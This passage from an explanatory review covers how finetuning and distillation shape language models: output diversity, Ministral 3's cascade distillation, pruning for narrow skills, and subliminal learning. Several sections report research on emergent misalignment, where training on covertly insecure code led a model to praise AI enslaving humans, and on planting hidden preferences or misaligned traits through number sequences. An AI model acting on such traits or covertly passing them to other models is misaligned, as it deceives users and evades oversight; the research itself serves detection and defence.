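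The models' answers became more accurate as well as more varied. The median total variation distance from the human answers fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. The collision ratios stayed close to 1 in comparisons with people whose answers were not in the training data, but this is an easier test than predicting answers to new questions.

The third experiment used people's submitted solutions to coding problems. It counted two programs as similar if few edits would turn the structure of one into that of the other. Before finetuning, the four models' median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models more varied than the human programmers and both Gemma models less varied. Finetuning on human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1, reducing variety in the Qwen models and increasing it in the Gemma models. The comparison covers only programs that Python could parse, so for one model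 only 986 of the 2,647 problems could be compared before finetuning.

The two papers are compatible because in both, a finetuned model takes on the diversity of its examples. Springer and colleagues' examples were narrower than the pretraining data, while Skobelev and colleagues' came from the population they wanted to imitate. Skobelev and colleagues' survey results also suggest that the original post-training had suppressed variety rather than destroyed it, since finetuning on a few thousand short answers brought it back. But the models also learned what people think from those answers, so the experiment can't show how much of the variety was recovered and how much was newly learned.

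#### Collapse that more data won't cure

Reinforcement learning adds another cause of collapse, because its optimum differs from the human distribution even with unlimited data. But the reward-tilting formula doesn't always reduce variety. In the earlier example, the collision probability rises from 0.38 to 0.49 with $\beta=0.5$, but falls from 0.38 to 0.35 with a stronger penalty of $\beta=2$, because a mild tilt toward the rarest response evens out the probabilities.

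Human preferences tend to push the other way. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that annotators prefer text that a base model finds likely, even among equally correct responses. If this preference adds $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to the reward, and responses are otherwise rewarded equally, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$. With $\alpha=\beta$, three equally good responses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 move to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so the most typical response gains probability and the other two lose it.

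Model families lose variety at different stages. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison in which some families lost most of it during supervised finetuning and others during preference training.

### Narrow finetuning with broad effects

All of this evidence concerns outputs. The clearest evidence that finetuning acts on general features inside a model came from an unexpected result of training on a narrow task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without disclosing the flaw. The finetuned model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as praise for AI systems enslaving humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these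 questions.

In a control experiment, the finetuning data contained the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as a security class. That model showed no broad misalignment, so the code alone didn't cause it. The user's request changes what kind of assistant the code suggests. On the mixture view of prompting, secretly flawed code is evidence for a malicious author, and finetuning on it seems to have raised the weight of such authors across all kinds of prompts.

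Later work found features inside the models that fit this explanation. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's vectors before and after finetuning. One of the features that grew stronger was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Adding it to the original model's vectors produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's vectors reduced such answers. Finetuning the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

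*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, adds evidence that different datasets act on the same feature. They extracted a direction from one misaligned Qwen model. Removing it from the vectors of other models, finetuned on different harmful data, greatly reduced their misalignment too. The first model had only nine small trainable additions to its weights. Six contributed to misalignment in general, and two contributed mainly to misalignment on the subject of the finetuning data.

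These results count against the strongest version of Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis, in which a model handles each case with a separate mechanism. Training on bad code changed the model's answers about politics, which couldn't have happened if code and conversation had nothing in common inside the model. The results also show that developers can't easily change a shared feature for one purpose and leave the others alone. In a follow-up, Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained models to give bad advice on only one subject, but they had to add a KL penalty that kept behaviour on other subjects the same. Without it, training produced general misalignment, which fitted the data with a smaller change to the weights.

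## What does distillation pass on to a smaller or narrower model?

A finetuned model starts from the pretrained weights, so it inherits the pretrained model's representation as well as its predictions. The simplest form of distillation trains the student only to match the teacher's predictions. Two models with identical predictions can compute them in completely different ways, and a small student rarely matches its teacher exactly. What the student learns from the teacher therefore depends on the training text, the measure of error and the student's initial weights.

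### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the standard distillation method in 2015. The teacher assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary at each position in a text, and the student is trained on the same text to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. Ordinary next-token training supplies only one correct token per position, so the student would have to piece together the alternatives from many similar contexts. The teacher supplies them all at once.

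Most of the probabilities on that list are tiny and hardly affect the loss. Developers can give them more influence by dividing both models' scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$P_T(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens scores of 5, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01 at a temperature of 1, but 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06 at a temperature of 2. The higher temperature makes the student's training depend more on how the teacher ranks the unlikely tokens.

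If developers can't get the teacher's probabilities, they can train the student on text the teacher wrote. The target is still the teacher's distribution, because next-token training fits a model to whatever distribution its text comes from. But each position again supplies only one sampled token, so the student needs more examples.

In both cases, the student learns from contexts it did not write. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, and it may not have learned how to recover from them. The orbit models drifted off course for the same reason. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published a simple version in 2025. The reward for each token the student samples is the teacher's log-probability for that token minus the student's. If the student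 gives the token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is −1.39.

The teacher can also be the same model as the student, but with a prompt. Researchers call this context distillation, and *Distill to Detect* (2026) used it to plant hidden preferences. The teacher had a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that expressed a preference, and the student had no such prompt. The student completed sequences of digits, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's until it had the preference without the prompt. Training on a fixed set of the teacher's outputs was much less efficient.

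### The direction of the KL divergence

The KL divergence isn't symmetric, so developers have to choose a direction. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, and the student is too limited to match them. One possible student spreads its probability evenly (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and another concentrates on the first token (0.90, 0.05, 0.05).

| Student | Forward: KL(teacher, student) | Reverse: KL(student, teacher) |
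|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Peaked | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The spread student has the lower loss in the forward direction, which weights each error by the teacher's probability. The peaked student gives the third token almost no probability, which adds 1.12 nats to its loss before the other terms offset some of it. The reverse direction weights errors by the student's own probability. The spread student puts a third of its probability on a token that is unlikely under the teacher, which adds 0.94 nats to its loss, while the peaked student's error on a token it rarely produces adds little.

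A student trained with forward KL covers more of the teacher's range of responses, but it also produces some output the teacher would hardly ever produce. Reverse KL gives cleaner output but can drop whole classes of valid responses. The choice matters most when the student is much smaller than the teacher, because a student that could match its teacher exactly would bring either divergence to zero.

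Reverse KL suits on-policy training because it is an average over the student's own samples. Thinking Machines Lab's reward, for example, averages to exactly minus the reverse KL. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also used reverse KL for most of its on-policy experiments, but switched to forward KL when keeping only the teacher's most probable tokens. *Distill to Detect* used the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence. Mistral used forward KL to pretrain its Ministral 3 models.

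### Ministral 3

Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, described how Mistral made base models with 14, 8 and 3 billion weights from Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion. The process, which they call cascade distillation, has these steps:

1. They prune the 24-billion-weight parent to 14 billion weights.
2. They train the pruned model to match the parent's probabilities, with contexts of up to 16,384 tokens.
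3. They train one copy further on contexts of up to 262,144 tokens, which gives the finished base model.
4. They prune another copy from step 2 to 8 billion weights and repeat the process, then do the same for 3 billion.

The pruning keeps the parts that seem to matter most across a large sample of data. It removes the layers with the lowest ratio of output size to input size, and the units with the weakest average activity in each layer's small network. It also rotates the residual stream and keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. The discarded directions may still matter, so the training after each cut has to repair the damage.

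The Ministral 3 models were trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Qwen3. *Ministral 3* describes the computation as a fraction of what training from scratch would take but gives no figure. We can roughly estimate it from the usual rule that training takes about six operations per weight per token and a forward pass takes about two. With 3 trillion tokens, the 14-billion-weight model would need about 13% of the computation for a model of its size trained on 36 trillion, including the teacher's forward passes. The figure is about 31% for the 3-billion-weight model, because running the teacher takes more computation than training the student. Neither estimate includes pretraining the parent.

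Training on forward KL alone worked better than every weighted combination of forward KL and next-token loss that the developers tried. Adding the next-token loss shifts the student's target from the teacher's distribution towards that of the corpus. The result suggests that, for a small student, a good teacher's estimate of the distribution is more useful than the single tokens that occur in the text. With forward KL alone, however, the student is trained to match the teacher's distribution, including its errors, rather than the distribution of the data.

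The next table gives some of the scores of the parent and the three base models.

| Test | Parent, 24B | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 91.6 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 85.5 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| Natural Questions (facts people search for) | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
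| MATH (competition problems) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |

The smallest model kept 93% of the parent's score on school science but only 64% on Natural Questions. Isolated facts are probably the hardest thing to fit into fewer weights, because no rule connects them. (The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, since ARC and MMLU are multiple-choice tests and guessing earns points.)

All three students beat the parent on MATH, which is hard to explain if they only imitated the parent's base version. One possible reason is that their teacher was post-trained. In a separate experiment, the 3-billion-weight model learned mathematics and code much better from a post-trained version of Mistral Small than from the base version, and learned factual knowledge about equally well from both. A student of a post-trained teacher is no longer learning the distribution of internet text, even if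 the student's developers call it a base model.

A stronger teacher helped students in post-training but not in pretraining. Students pretrained with Mistral Medium 3 as the teacher did worse than those trained with Mistral Small, even though Medium 3 is larger and more capable. The pruned students start with weights from Mistral Small, which may make that model easier for them to imitate, but the developers report that earlier research found a similar gap.

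### Narrow skills that need broad data

Ministral 3's models are smaller than their parent but still general. A developer may need a model for only one job. Training a small model on data for that job alone, without first training a general one, fails on an artificial task that Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) built in *On the creation of narrow AI*.

Each input has four control bits and 64 task bits, and each control bit is assigned its own set of four task bits. When one control bit is on, the network has to output whether the four task bits in its set contain an odd or even number of ones. When all four control bits are on, it has to do the same for the 16 task bits in all four sets combined.

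Of 40 networks trained on an equal mix of the four simple skills and the composite one, 27 learned the composite skill within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite skill learned it within 2 billion examples.

On these odd-or-even problems, a network does no better than chance until it uses all 16 relevant bits, and there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64. There are only 635,376 ways to choose four. Once a network has the four simple answers, it only needs to combine four values to perform the composite skill. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster than networks with one, which fits the idea that the first layer computes the simple answers and the second combines them. Worked solutions in the data similarly helped the parity models that Tsilivis and colleagues trained.

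A teacher might not solve this problem either. A network that has fully learned the composite skill gives probabilities close to 0 and 1, which contain little more information than the correct answers do. This suggests that a student may need the simple skills in its training data even when it has a perfect teacher, though the researchers didn't test this.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the task is contrived and that they don't know how common such strong effects are in real data. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad corpus of text. But the result offers a reason why the best models for a narrow job are often general ones. Broad data may contain the simple steps that make a hard skill learnable.

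### Cutting a skill out of a general model

If a skill needs broad training, a developer could train a general model and then remove everything except that skill. The removal would be easy if each skill had its own neurons.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated composite skills, each built on three simple skills. They then removed neurons one by one, starting with those that mattered least for the first composite skill. Accuracy fell quickly, but brief further training on that skill restored it, even after heavier pruning. This training was too brief for a network to learn the skill from scratch. Even when they had pruned as much as they could while keeping the first skill recoverable, they could often recover part of the second skill too. The overlap between the two skills varied a lot between training runs.

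This is compatible with the finding that transformers kept five parallel processes in nearly orthogonal subspaces, because features can have separate directions and still be impossible to separate by removing neurons. Suppose one feature increases the activity of two neurons together, along the direction (1, 1), and another increases the first while decreasing the second, along (1, −1). The directions are at right angles, so a linear probe can read either feature without interference from the other. But each feature uses both neurons, so removing either neuron makes the two features indistinguishable.

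Extra training can line the two up. Michaud and colleagues continued training on the first skill while adding a penalty called the group lasso:

$$R(\theta)=\sum_g\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains all the weights going into and out of one neuron. The penalty is lowest when whole neurons have zero weights, so training moves the useful computation into a few neurons and shrinks the rest. After this training, the researchers could prune more neurons without losing the first skill and could no longer recover the second skill at any level of pruning.

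They then compared pruning with distillation on two more natural tasks. The first was recognising even digits, starting from a network that could recognise all ten digits. They counted the neurons and training examples each method needed to reach 97% accuracy. Pruning did better than distillation (at a temperature of 20) and training from scratch. Only pruning consistently reached that accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

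The second task was predicting Python code. The researchers pruned Llama 3.2, which has about a billion weights, and retrained it on Python. They also trained new models from random weights, some on the code alone and some to match the probabilities of an 8-billion-weight Llama at a temperature of 2. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned models had a much lower loss than the new ones.

These comparisons favour pruning because the pruned models start with pretrained weights, while the distilled ones start with random weights. They show how valuable inherited weights are, but not that developers should avoid distillation. Ministral 3 uses pruning to pass on the weights and distillation to repair them.

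After enough retraining, removing components of Llama at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons. The evidence is good for neurons, because their estimates of a neuron's importance correlated fairly well (0.80) with the effect of removing it. For the dimensions of the residual stream, the correlation was only 0.05, so choosing by estimated importance was hardly different from choosing at random.

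Michaud and colleagues describe two possible explanations of what makes a model general. If a general model is a large collection of separate mechanisms, developers should be able to move the relevant ones into a small model. If it relies on one unified algorithm, a narrow model may never be as strong as a general one. Their Python experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because they didn't test what else the pruned models could still do. A model that recovers its Python ability after losing half its neurons may have kept many other abilities too. On the artificial task, a network's skills could be separated, but only after further training had rearranged them. They were not as cleanly separated in the representation that ordinary training produced.

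### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody intended to teach. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. After removing anything that referred to the trait, they finetuned a copy of the original model on these sequences. The copy then named owls as its favourite animal more often. The effect also occurred when the training data was code or written reasoning, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour like that of the models finetuned on insecure code. It was mostly absent when the teacher and student started from different models.

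Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student have the same starting weights, and a small change $\Delta$ to those weights gives the teacher its trait. Let the matrix $J$ contain the rate at which each output on the training inputs changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If training reduces the squared difference, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

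$$\delta=\eta J^TJ\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher's change came from one gradient step on its own loss, the student's step can't raise that loss either, as long as both steps are small. This holds whatever the training inputs are.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, which both start at zero. Its preference for owls is $a$, and its output on number sequences is $a+b$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $a$ to 0.1, which also raises its number output to 0.1. When the student is trained to match that number output, gradient descent raises $a$ and $b$ equally until each is 0.05. The student thus acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls from numbers alone. If the student is instead a different model, whose number output is $b-a$,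 matching the same output lowers $a$ to −0.05, so its preference for owls decreases.

### How far the effect reaches

The theorem covers a single small training step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined longer training in a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

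The student learned to recognise digits from updates that were only slightly aligned with the direction that would improve this skill. The average cosine was 0.0075, but it was positive in 78% of steps. When the researchers removed this alignment from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that, in similar networks, the student first improved and then got worse as the teacher moved further from their shared starting weights. The paper also tested a less favourable case, in which the student matched the ordinary digit outputs of a teacher with a hidden fault in recognising clothes. A very narrow conventional network passed on about 41% of the fault, wider ones passed on less, and convolutional networks passed on almost none.

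In language models, distillation seems to pass on the trait as a direction in the residual stream. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average shift that a prompt such as "You love cats" causes in the teacher's vectors. When they added this shift to the teacher's vectors without the prompt, the teacher generated number sequences that transmitted the trait. The student learned a shift closely aligned with the teacher's, and undoing it removed more than half of the behaviour. The preference didn't transfer for animals, such as raccoons and giraffes, whose direction had no effect on the original model's preferences.

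The same direction affects answers about animals in a way that makes sense, but its effect on numbers is peculiar to the model. Blank and colleagues found that directions from one OLMo model made a Qwen model's number sequences harder to predict. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, report that students sometimes come to prefer something similar to the teacher's favourite, which also suggests that the numbers carry an approximate direction. "Preference" may not be the right word, though. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with teachers that love an animal can't distinguish a student that took on the preference from one that took on only the concept.

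The effect can be fragile. For *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With Qwen's default system prompt in both finetuning and testing, mentions of wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. With a ChatGPT system prompt in both, mentions reached 97.9%. Without a system prompt in testing, mentions reached only about 13% in either case. The effect was strongest for medium-sized LoRA corrections and disappeared when the researchers finetuned all the weights.

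Tang and colleagues dispute part of this, because they found transfer when they finetuned all the weights of a small Pythia model. They also tested whether the teacher and student need the same starting weights. They trained thousands of students on numbers from teachers that favoured an animal, and counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student. The table gives the share of such students and the median rise in probability among them.

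| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median rise among these (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is well above chance, so transfer doesn't strictly require a shared start. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a sufficient condition for transfer. But transfer between different models was usually very weak, and the strongest cases in Pythia often came after training so long that the students got worse at predicting ordinary text.

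Part of the signal is in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer within the same model in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger, post-trained models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the form of the signal seems to vary between models.

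In on-policy distillation, by contrast, students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. The student receives the teacher's probabilities for every token, including animal names, even if no animal appears in the text. A teacher that favoured bears put bear-related words among its ten most probable tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. When the researchers kept only the top ten tokens and excluded animal names from the loss, transfer dropped sharply. Some remained when teacher and student came from the same model, but almost none passed from the Pythia model with 160 million weights to the one with 410 million. Most of what had passed between those two models was therefore directly visible in the teacher's probabilities.
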